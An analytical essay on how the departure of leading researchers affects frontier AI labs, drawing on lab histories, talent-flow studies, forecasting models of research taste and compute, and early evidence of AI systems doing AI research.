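| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 31 |

Carbon's score is Google's own claim, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Meta's best model scored at most 50, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on 27 October and Argon came next.

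### OpenAI

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 after doing some of OpenAI's most important work. Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research. Tom Brown was first author on the 2020 paper about GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led OpenAI's research on how models improve as developers add compute. About a quarter of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper ended up at Anthropic.

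OpenAI released GPT-3 about 15 months after GPT-2. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3 and after the founders had left. Their departure may have caused some of the delay, but GPT-4 also needed far more compute, and OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting it after training ended in August 2022. During those months OpenAI released ChatGPT, which no other company could match for popularity. Even if the departures slowed OpenAI down, it kept its lead at the time.

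The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic did give it a serious competitor. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4. By October 2026 its Opus 5.5 was a point ahead of OpenAI's best model on the index, and in November Fable 5.2 scored 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. The harm to OpenAI was that customers and researchers went to Anthropic instead, which OpenAI's list of releases doesn't show.

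The founders' departure also affected the field differently than if they had refused to work at any lab. They created another frontier lab, continued similar research, and raised money for chips that might otherwise have gone to another company or to none.

OpenAI lost another group of senior people in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, left in May, months after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. Mealha describes him as one of the main intellectual architects of the boom in generative AI. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led the team behind ChatGPT, left for Anthropic in August. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned in September, on the same day as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who ran the later stages of training.

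OpenAI filled its top research posts with its own staff. Jakub Pachocki, who had led the training of GPT-4, became chief scientist, and Mark Chen took over much of McGrew's work. A lab with several researchers this capable can lose one without searching for a successor, though it then has fewer people who could fill the next vacancy.

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, four months after Sutskever left. The release is weak evidence that OpenAI could manage without him, because the company listed him among the model's foundational contributors. GPT-5 is a better test because OpenAI released it in August 2025, 15 months after he left. But it used the kind of reasoning that OpenAI had developed for o1, so it was still built partly on his work.

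Sutskever's next company, Safe Superintelligence, offers some evidence of what a leading researcher can do without his old lab. Investors valued it at about $32 billion in 2025, Mealha reports, and by the spring of 2026 it had not released a commercial product. The lack of a product is weak evidence that he depended on OpenAI, because the company announced at the start that it would not sell ordinary products before building superintelligence.

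### Meta

Meta released the disappointing Llama 4 in April 2025. By the summer, it was hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic for Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Mark Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, one of the foundational contributors to OpenAI's o1, the lab's chief scientist.

The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after most of these recruits arrived. This gave Meta a new line of models within a year of Llama 4. But in late October, Meta's best model still ranked behind at least five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, the week Fable 5.2 took first place, Meta released Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks that a larger model has planned, according to PYMNTS.

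One might have expected better results from Meta if its recruits were as valuable as their pay suggests. But its competitors were also improving, so Meta could have improved a great deal and still ranked below them. Nobody knows how its models would have scored if it had kept the Llama team and hired no one.

Meta's spending makes the recruits' contribution even harder to identify. Its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. Even if Muse Spark was far better than Llama 4, a more ordinary team with the extra chips might have achieved part of the improvement.

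Meta also lost some people in the reorganisation. WIRED reported that two of the recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI after less than a month. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013, left at the end of 2025 to start a company. He might have left anyway, because he had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. But a lab that pays newcomers far more than its existing staff risks losing some of those staff.

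Anthropic took the opposite approach to pay and did better. Amodei has said that it will let employees leave for higher offers from Google or OpenAI rather than raise their salaries, 新智元 reports. It still attracted Andrej Karpathy, who had led AI at Tesla, in May 2026. Researchers may have wanted to join Anthropic because its models were already good, so its success doesn't show that recruits made the models good.

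### Google

Noam Shazeer has left Google twice, first in 2021, after the company declined to release a chatbot that he and Daniel De Freitas had built. OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year later. Google had the right researcher and a working chatbot, but its managers were unwilling to release it.

After ChatGPT's release, Google combined more of its AI work under Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. It had released two generations of Gemini models before it rehired Shazeer in August 2024. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*, the company wanted him specifically to improve its reasoning models. He became a co-lead of Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

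Gemini improved quickly after Shazeer returned. Google released an experimental reasoning model four months later, and three months after that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which topped several public rankings. The Straits Times' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to leave for rival ChatGPT’s OpenAI* repeats the common view that he helped close the gap with ChatGPT. But when he left in June 2026, The Decoder wrote that Google's reasoning models still had not caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

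The two accounts are compatible, since Gemini could have closed much of the gap but not all of it. Neither separates Shazeer's contribution from those of Dean, Vinyals and the thousands of others who worked on the models. Google had also merged its research groups more than a year before he came back, and the merger may have begun to help by then.

Chang (2026) reports in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* that Shazeer was to research methods for building models at OpenAI. According to Outlook Business' *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures*, John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic the same week. He had spent nine years at Google DeepMind and helped develop AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who were core authors of AlphaFold 3 and also worked on Gemini, followed him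 to Anthropic.

Google's loss of a protein researcher may not show up in Gemini's scores. The loss could still be greater than if only this eminent scientist had left, because two colleagues who knew his methods went to the same competitor. The study of inventors who lost a teammate suggests that people who have worked together for years are more valuable to each other than strangers of equal ability.

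Google's later releases are a rough test of how much it needed Shazeer. In the months after he left, it shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, although it had unveiled the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. It then moved on to Gemini 4 Argon. On the new index that Artificial Analysis published on 27 October, Argon scored seven points below OpenAI's best model and eight below Anthropic's.

The nine-point difference between Google's Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon is weak evidence of any one researcher's value, because Google's staff can hardly have changed much between the two models. Anyone judging Google that day could reasonably have concluded that the departures had hurt it, but the next day Google announced Carbon and claimed first place with a score of 59. Within weeks, Fable 5.2 was six points ahead of Carbon.

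Carbon also came only four months after Shazeer's announcement, so he may have helped choose its design or directed some of the experiments behind it. If his departure hurt Google, the effect is more likely to appear in the models it releases in 2027.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 with five co-founders, including Schulman, Zoph and Lilian Weng. Weng had joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on robotics before becoming a vice-president for research and safety. The start-up raised $2 billion that summer at a valuation of $8 billion before the investment (Axios, *AI startup founders are in flux*, 2026).

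Four of the six co-founders left within a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, after earlier turning down its largest reported offer. Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with another researcher, Sam Schoenholz. Fortune (2026) reports that at least two more researchers were leaving the same week, and that the two companies gave their staff conflicting reasons for Zoph's exit. Soumith Chintala, who helped create the widely used programming library PyTorch, replaced Zoph as chief technology officer.

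Weng left Thinking Machines on 28 July 2026, saying that the workload was damaging her health. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that OpenAI confirmed the next day that she would rejoin it to work on using AI models to build better ones. According to Dagens PS's *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*, she had considered a narrower job at the start-up but decided it would not work. With her return, OpenAI had regained three of the senior people it lost in 2024.

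By then, 13 of the lab's 42 original employees had left, according to Business Insider. The same proportion of the roughly 4,000 people OpenAI employed in 2025 would be more than 1,200. With losses on this scale, the lab was the most likely of the four to suffer visibly.

Thinking Machines Lab kept releasing models after three co-founders left. Its *Inkling* (2026) introduced the first model the company had trained from scratch, on 15 July. The lab released a second generation on 5 November, about three months after Weng left. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the second generation's improvement to changes at every stage of training, including more efficient early training and a single large run of reinforcement learning.

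Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the index, 18 points more than the first-generation small model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). It would be the best open model from outside China once Thinking Machines released the weights. Some of the gain came from having the model write about four times as much text per task, which costs users more. The leading closed models scored about twice as high, but they are much more expensive and come from much richer companies.

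The lab survived the loss of most of its founders and improved afterwards. It was so new when the first co-founders left that it had no earlier model to compare with Inkling. If all six founders had stayed, it might have released the same model in July, or a much better one in January. Investors had expected the founders to stay, and losing them may make it harder for a company to raise money for its next training run.

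### How growing compute hides a loss

All four labs released better models over time, including those that had lost important people. They were also buying more chips every year, and a lab with more chips can improve its models even if its research gets worse.

Suppose a lab triples its compute every year, and a researcher's departure makes all of that compute 10% less productive. The lab now needs about 1.11 times as much compute (1/0.9) to get the same results. It will have that much in about five weeks. If several departures made its compute half as productive, recovering would take about seven and a half months.

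In both cases, an outsider who compared the lab's models from before the departures with those from a year later would see an improvement. But the lab would still be five weeks or seven and a half months behind where it could have been, and in a close race the longer delay would probably move it from first place to last. To detect the delay, we would need to know how the same lab would have done if the researcher had stayed. Comparing the lab with its rivals is a poor substitute because they may have hired her.

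The delay between research and release makes the comparison even harder. If GPT-4 is typical, a lab may spend the first six months or more after a departure releasing work the person helped with. If we wait two years until all of that work has been released, too many other things will have changed, including who else has left.

Hires and departures at AI labs aren't random, unlike the sudden deaths of scientists studied in other fields. Sutskever left OpenAI after a fight over who should run it, and Meta hired because it had fallen behind. A researcher who joins a lab that is about to succeed may get credit for work that others had nearly finished.

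These cases rule out the claim that a lab would collapse or stop making progress without a particular leading researcher. Losing one could still delay a lab's progress by several months, which would matter a great deal to someone worried about how soon powerful AI arrives.

### Recipes, failed experiments and debugging

A researcher who changes labs takes knowledge as well as talent. 智能涌现 reports that Chinese recruiters and researchers call the most valuable part of this knowledge a "recipe". A recipe includes the size of the model, the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the small tricks that make them work. Much of it comes from failed experiments, which labs rarely publish. The researcher also brings debugging experience. If a long training run starts to go wrong, someone who has seen the fault before may recognise it in an hour, while others spend days looking for it.

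This knowledge is valuable because it is expensive to acquire. A complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million ($14 million), so a recruit who prevents one mistaken experiment can save the lab several years' worth of her salary.

According to the article, Zhou Chang led the early training of Alibaba's multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. He joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year and quickly helped it make a breakthrough in multimodal models. That work became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's successful video generator.

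In 2026 Cheng Ye'an, who had been a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 models, moved to Moonshot AI. Moonshot listed him as an author of the technical report on its K3 model. An industry source said he had mainly worked on training K3 to write software with little supervision, a particular strength of Zhipu's.

In both cases the new employer got better at something the recruit had done at the old one. This could be because know-how moves with people, but it could also be because the recruits were very good at their speciality, or because a company that hires a specialist usually gives the speciality more money and chips. The article also relies largely on people in the industry, some of them recruiters, who have an interest in making the right hire sound decisive.

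When a researcher leaves, the old lab loses their talent but keeps its know-how. After Cheng left Zhipu, his former colleagues still knew how they had trained GLM-4.5. In October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was one of the two leading models with downloadable weights, according to Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's newest model, K3.1 Pro, scored higher but was not yet available to download. Zhipu had lost an advantage over Moonshot but could still make good models.

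A move between labs can therefore benefit the field. Suppose again that Labs X and Y would each produce 100 units of progress a year and Anna adds two wherever she works. If she moves from X to Y and brings only her talent, the total stays at 202. But if she also teaches Y something worth three units that X continues to use, the total rises to 205. 智能涌现 compares this to a star chef changing restaurants, where no restaurant keeps its lead for long but more of them serve good food.

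A researcher considering a move from one frontier lab to another would bring knowledge of what her old lab had learned, which an equally talented hire from a university wouldn't have. She may therefore affect the field more than the difference in talent between her and the next-best candidate suggests.

American labs exchange people in much the same way. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a tightly connected ecosystem in which companies hire from the same small pool, invest in one another and buy one another's services. Schulman, for example, went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab within about six months. Even if researchers who move reveal no secrets, they are likely to remember which approaches failed at their previous labs.

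Some knowledge leaks even when no researcher changes labs. According to 智能涌现, candidates in China sometimes explain their current team's methods during job interviews, which have become the most frequent way for technical details to leak. The interviewing lab may therefore learn part of what it wanted even from a researcher who declines its offer.

ByteDance has prepared for departures by keeping more people than it needs. One employee said that its model group, Seed, maintains two teams of similar ability in some of its most important areas. If a competitor hired one whole team, the other could take over, and the employee said that even losing someone in a central role would cause little disruption. How replaceable a researcher is therefore depends partly on what her employer will spend, and a start-up with 42 people can't keep a second team in reserve.

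ByteDance's managers still seem to have considered departures harmful. Seed lost almost 70 key technical staff in 2025, and at the end of the year the company raised bonus spending by 35% and lifted the maximum pay at every grade. The second team may keep a project going but not stop competitors from learning the company's methods.

Rivals also try to cause such losses. An employee of a large Chinese company said it had identified the ten most important people at a competitor and was approaching all of them. If they wouldn't join, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors, because either result would weaken the competitor. This account is anonymous, but it is direct evidence that some employers value depriving a rival of a researcher as well as gaining her work.

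### Moves between firms and their later value

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, looked for the effects of such moves across thousands of companies. They used a database of about 535 million employment records to track workers who moved between listed firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a worker as AI talent if the title or description of the job the worker left contained at least one of 213 AI-related terms.

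They then gave each firm a score using PageRank, a method that Google developed to rank web pages. A firm scores highly if it attracts workers from other firms that score highly. In a year with N firms,

score of firm A = 0.15 / N + 0.85 × (sum, over all other firms, of each firm's score × the share of its departing AI workers who went to A).

If 100 AI workers leave a high-scoring firm and 20 of them go to A, the firm they left adds a fifth of its score to the sum. A hundred recruits from obscure firms might add less than those 20.

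When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly its shares and debt minus its cash) was about 2.3% higher the following year than otherwise expected. This estimate accounts for the firm's assets and the number of people it employs, including AI staff. The association with operating profit was smaller, at about 1.3%, and less certain.

Li and colleagues also studied firms that had suddenly risen in the ranking, and matched each with a similar firm in the same industry that had not. Over the following years, the firms that had risen were worth about 10% more than their matches (95% confidence interval about 1% to 21%). Their revenue also grew, but the evidence for higher profits was inconclusive.

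Hiring from the right places may have made these firms more capable. But good prospects attract both researchers and investors, so a promising firm's score and value would rise together even if its recruits achieved nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their matching can't exclude it, because investors and recruits may learn of a promising plan before it affects anything in the data.

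In 2022, the 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers received 73% of those who changed firms, up from 56% in 2010. But the leading firms changed often. In an average year, 27% of the most central American firms in the AI network dropped out of the top tenth, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers. First place on the Intelligence Index similarly changed hands in the autumn of 2026.

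The study is a limited guide to frontier labs. It excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies, and its data end around the time of ChatGPT's release. It counts a new graduate and the head of a training run as one worker each, so its 2.3% figure is not an estimate of a leading researcher's value. A firm's score depends on the people who join it, so the result concerns firms that hired well and doesn't measure the damage to the firms those people left.

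## How much would AI research slow without the best researchers?

We can't tell from a lab's releases how much progress it lost when a leading researcher left, because its compute grows every year. Forecasters have tried to calculate the loss by modeling how research works. Most of them wanted to predict how fast AI would advance once AI systems did the research, but to do that they also had to estimate how much better the best human researchers are than the rest.

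### Labour, taste and compute

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts when AI systems will automate AI research. In its model, a lab's progress on algorithms depends on how many experiments it can run and how much it learns from each. Running experiments takes compute and also labour, to program and supervise them. How much the lab learns depends on research taste. The model combines the three in one formula:

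research effort = T × (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

T is taste, C is compute for experiments, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on compute. Economists call the part in brackets a constant-elasticity function, which they also use for many other pairs of inputs, such as workers and machines.

The substitution parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, a lab that loses half its compute can make up for it by hiring enough people. If ρ is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on the scarcer input, as in a car factory with plenty of wheels and few engines.

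Suppose ρ is −1, labour and compute have equal weight, and taste is 1. A lab with one unit each of labour and compute produces one unit of research. A lab with ten times the labour and the same compute produces only 1.82 units. The table shows how each lab's output would respond to a change.

| Change | Labour 1, compute 1 | Labour 10, compute 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the staff | +33% | +5% |
| Half the staff | −33% | −8% |
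| Twice the compute | +33% | +83% |
| Taste 10% better | +10% | +10% |

At the lab with scarce compute, an unlimited number of extra staff would raise output by only 10%, to 2 units. One researcher who improved the lab's taste by 10% would raise it as much. This follows from the formula, in which output is proportional to taste and staff numbers affect only how many experiments the lab runs. If staff also helped choose better experiments, for example by criticising one another's plans, losing some of them would reduce output more than the table suggests.

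The AI Futures model uses a value of ρ much closer to zero, about −0.155. But it also assumes that coders get in one another's way, so four times as many coders get only twice as much done. If labour and compute had equal weight, doubling the coding staff would let a lab run about 19% more experiments.

Nobody knows these values well. The model's 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to about 200 times. The forecasters warn that only some of their values are based on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses."

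### How much better are the best researchers?

AI 2027, a scenario about how AI might speed up its own development, puts the research taste of a lab's best researchers at about 3 times that of its median researchers. The figure comes from a survey of eight people. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go at their company if everyone were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median.

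The median answer was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, and the remaining factor of about 1.9 presumably came from carrying them out better.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a lab with today's mixture of researchers works 2.5 times as fast as the imaginary company of median researchers, and that the imaginary company of the best researchers works 2.5 times as fast again, or 6.25 times as fast as the median company. If so, a lab that replaced everyone above the median with median researchers would work at about 40% of its present speed, even if it also raised its weakest staff to the median.

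Eight friends are a small and unrepresentative sample, and none of them had ever seen a company like either of the two in the question. Kokotajlo and Lifland later warned that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment." Combining such guesses can also produce implausible results. When they multiplied together their guesses for each way superhuman AI researchers would speed up work, they got a speedup of 417 times. They thought this was too high and settled on 25.

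The AI Futures model of December 2025 assumes a slightly larger gap, with the best researcher in a thousand learning 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. In the model, each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by about 1.5. The forecasters also surveyed 12 people about the shape of this curve. They compared how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with how much it rises per standard deviation between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the top meant the best of a thousand researchers and 0.95 if it meant the best of a hundred, so respondents did not think that taste shoots up among the very best. The forecasters said to take these answers "with a huge grain of salt."

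A lab that loses its best researcher would rarely have to replace her with a median one. On the model's curve for a lab of a thousand researchers, the best is at 3.7, the second-best at about 3.4 and the tenth-best at about 2.7. The difference between first and second is therefore about 9%, much smaller than a reader would expect from the headline figure.

The lab's loss also depends on how researchers' judgements combine. The AI Futures model takes a plain average of everyone's taste. On that assumption, if the ten best of a thousand researchers left, the lab's taste would fall by only about 2%. But labs do not give everyone an equal say. If the ten best chose all the important experiments and the next ten took over when they left, the average taste of the people choosing would fall from about 3.1 to 2.5, or about a fifth.

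The second assumption seems closer to how a frontier lab works, since a few people direct the large training runs. A reader made a similar objection to the model, and one of the forecasters replied that they had planned to replace the average but hadn't done so in time. So the same estimate of individual taste can imply a loss of 2% or 20%, depending on an assumption that the surveys didn't test.

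Even if losing the best researchers slowed research by a fifth, AI progress as a whole would slow by less, because training compute would keep growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to that growth, so a 20% slowdown in the other half would slow overall progress by about 10%.

### A slow company and an automated one

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total compute, measured by how many H100s (a common AI chip) they have and for how long.

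| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All at the median of a frontier lab | A mixture, as at today's labs if they grew fast | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

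The automated company represents a lab whose AI researchers are as good as the best humans and work 50 times as fast. Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. He then argues that the automated company improves on the normal one by a similar amount, so it should progress at least ten times as fast, and his best guess is 20 times.

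The argument is aimed at people who think the slow company would be hopeless but doubt that automation would help much. They need to explain why today's labs happen to be at the point where better labour stops being useful. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than we do and have no researchers better than our median. Those aliens could look at a company like one of ours and conclude, just as confidently, that faster and better researchers would add little.

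The tenfold guess is a poor estimate of what the best researchers contribute, because the slow company also has much less time and a fifth of the staff. But Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a relevant exception, which is that the quality of the best researchers matters more than that of the median researcher. A few excellent people may already provide most of the benefit of having excellent researchers, in which case a lab would lose more by losing them than it would gain by raising everyone else to their level. Kokotajlo and Lifland's even split between that loss and that gain would then understate the loss.

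Critics of the comparison reply that compute is the real limit, because a lab can test new ideas properly only in experiments close to the scale of its largest models. Methods that help a small model can fail on a large one, and a very small model may be too weak to show whether a method works. Researchers probably could not have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on something as weak as GPT-2. If a lab can run only a few large experiments, 200,000 brilliant researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

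Greenblatt and Lifland answer that compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 or so years before they wrote, so the present balance between people and chips isn't special. The critics point out that the largest models grew too, so the number of experiments a lab could run near that scale may hardly have changed. Greenblatt replied that a lab short of compute could work on improving smaller models instead, which would give up several years of progress at first but allow many more relevant experiments.

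Informal polls suggest that compute matters a lot but isn't the only limit on research speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a Twitter poll with 185 answers, in which the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to make their research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of their compute. If compute were the only limit, they would have expected 10%. Researchers at frontier labs depend on compute more than these respondents do, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40%.

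These polls also give a rough idea of how much compute could replace taste. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute doubled the speed of research, which is the top of the range in the Twitter poll. A lab would then need about 50 times as much compute to make up for the factor of 3.25 between the best and median choice of experiments, which is more than any lab can buy in a year. It would need only about a third more compute to make up for a 9% difference, like the one between the best and second-best researchers on the AI Futures curve.

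The critics' argument therefore weakens the case for a huge speedup from automation, but it doesn't make leading researchers any less valuable. A lab that can run only a few large experiments a year loses more by choosing one badly than a lab that can run thousands.

### If a hundred people left at once

One contributor to an online forum guessed how many of the best people at the big American labs would have to leave to halve the pace of AI progress. Their first answer was between 25 and 1,000, and probably below 250. They gave this range a 75% chance of being right, but admitted that they had no relevant knowledge and were bad at judging such odds.

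The estimate starts from about 25,000 employees: 8,000 at OpenAI, 5,000 at Anthropic and 12,000 at Google DeepMind. The contributor roughly doubled the companies' existing staff to allow for growth, counted every employee as a researcher, and left out China. The contributor then assumed that the top 1%, or 250 people, do far more than anyone else, and that losing the best 100 would probably halve the pace of research. After reading that about 50 senior people had left OpenAI, and supposing that this had already slowed the company by half, the contributor raised the bottom of the range to 100.

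We can't confirm that supposition from OpenAI's record, because its compute was growing while it kept releasing better models. But we can work out how unequal researchers would have to be for the guess to be right. If nobody replaced them and everyone else worked as before, 1,000 departures could halve progress only if 4% of the staff had been doing half the work. That is roughly as unequal as the publication counts behind Lotka's law, under which the most productive 6% of authors make about 45% of contributions. For 100 departures to have the same effect, 0.4% of the staff would have to do half the work, which is much more unequal.

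The AI Futures model's plain average gives a very different answer. With 25,000 researchers on its curve, losing the best 100 would lower average taste by about 1%, and losing the best 1,000 by about 5%. An estimate near half requires assuming that the people who leave make decisions for most of the others and that their replacements are much worse at it. That makes the lower part of the range hard to believe, since the labs would still have hundreds of people who had worked closely with those who left.

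### Adding more people of the same quality

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples to help measure what autonomous AI agents contribute to it. The same comparison shows why credit for past discoveries can mislead. If each of n equally good researchers finds a share p of whatever ideas are left, together they find

1 − (1 − p)^n

of all the ideas. In the earlier example, with 100 ideas and p at one half, ten researchers find 99.9 of them, so each can claim credit for about ten. But nine researchers would have found 99.8. Whichever of the ten leaves, the lab loses only a tenth of one idea.

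The result depends on the researchers overlapping heavily. It is weaker if new ideas keep appearing, as they do when larger models make new methods possible, or if researchers notice different things. There is some evidence on the second point. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal. When they first worked alone, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance.

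After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, their agreement with people outside the pair reached 68% on the judgements they felt strongly about. So some of the original disagreement came from careless reading or other errors. The rest may reflect real differences in what experienced people consider promising. If leading researchers differ as much, a group of very good ones would cover more ideas than the apple-picking model allows, and might find some of the ideas an outstanding colleague would have found. The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so they are at best a rough guide to people who direct training runs.

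Adding people can't speed up some work, because one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that economists' usual models already allow for diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress. It argues that we also need to know how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort in parallel. If a lab can't use more effort in parallel, extra staff won't make up for losing a leading researcher who would have chosen a better next step.

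### What AI systems change

AI systems could make leading researchers more or less replaceable, depending on which part of research the systems take over. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to come first, because developers have plenty of code to train on and can easily check whether a program works. Checking whether an experiment was worth running is much harder.

They consider AI systems that write and run experiments about 100 times as fast as today's engineers but do not choose which ones to run. Algorithms would then improve only about five times as fast, because someone would still have to wait for results, interpret them and decide what to try next. In their scenario, a lab's best scientists direct large teams of AI agents. This is similar to the lab in the table with ten units of labour and one of compute, where adding staff hardly helps but better taste does.

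Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples in an orchard and, so far, takes only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose a lab's first-choice researcher could eventually reach all 100 apples, the next-best candidate 90, and the robots only the lowest 60. Without the robots, the first choice picks 11% more than the next-best candidate. With them, she adds 40 apples and the next-best candidate would add 30, so her contribution is a third larger. The lab would then have reason to pay her a larger percentage premium over the next-best candidate's pay.

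But if she declines the job, the lab still loses ten apples. If the formula instead treats taste as a multiplier, and better coding makes the lab five times as productive, then a lab with 10% less taste loses 10% of a much larger output. Which formula is right depends on whether a lab has a limited stock of good ideas at any time, which faster work would use up, or whether faster work keeps turning up new ones.

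The loss also causes a shorter delay when research is faster. If a lab's research taste falls by 10%, a year's worth of progress at today's speed takes about 40 days longer. At five times the speed, the same progress takes about eight days longer. A leading researcher could therefore become more valuable to her employer while having less effect on when a particular model arrives.

If AI systems also supply good taste, the best researcher becomes less valuable to the lab. In the apple-picking analogy, if she can reach 100 apples and the next-best candidate can reach 90, the lab loses ten apples when she declines. If robots can reach 95, it loses only five, and the next-best candidate adds nothing. In the AI Futures model, AI systems replace the weakest researchers first, so the very best keep their influence longest, until AI matches them too and human researchers are obsolete. *An apple picking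 model for AI R and D* emphasizes the long period before that point, when AI does research on its own but with diminishing returns. During that period, a lab should spend first on agents and then on people, who can still find what the agents can't.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index suggests that AI systems are moving beyond coding. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so the index will be too high if those models overrate work by AI.

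A share of the work is also different from a share of its value. In a survey by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the median participant thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR suspects that people often think about speed when they answer such questions, and that speed gains typically exceed gains in value. For example, AI can save a researcher many hours in building an interactive display of her data, even though the display hardly matters to the project and she would never have bothered to make it without AI.

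The same could be true of the index, since the 26% figure doesn't show which kinds of work it includes. If it consists mainly of routine projects, leading researchers are as necessary as before and have more help. If it includes decisions about which methods to try in the next large training run, they are already losing part of their advantage.

**Open-ended research.** Evidence from two projects supports the view that AI can take on the labour of research before it develops good research taste. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two projects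 are too few to show how often agents fail, and the original authors may also have judged the results against their own approach.

**Judging research proposals.** Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark to measure research judgement separately from engineering skill. They had researchers score proposals, selected 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other, and asked 19 AI models to predict which. Other researchers agreed with the preference 77% of the time, while the models' scores ranged from 41% to 60% (guessing would give 50%). Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model clearly, if narrowly, above chance.

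The human figure may be too low because the benchmark's developers often had to calculate it by comparing scores from two people, each of whom had rated only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, according to Anthropic. The models were well below both figures.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with taste. Several changed their predictions by as much as 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. Developers can probably correct errors like these sooner than they can teach a model to recognise an important idea.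 Fable 5 already improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

A high score would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark rewards a model for agreeing with researchers of moderate experience. A model with much better taste than theirs could score badly. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* avoids this problem by asking models to predict which papers will gain citations fastest. Its title states its conclusion, but citations are a poor measure of a paper's value.

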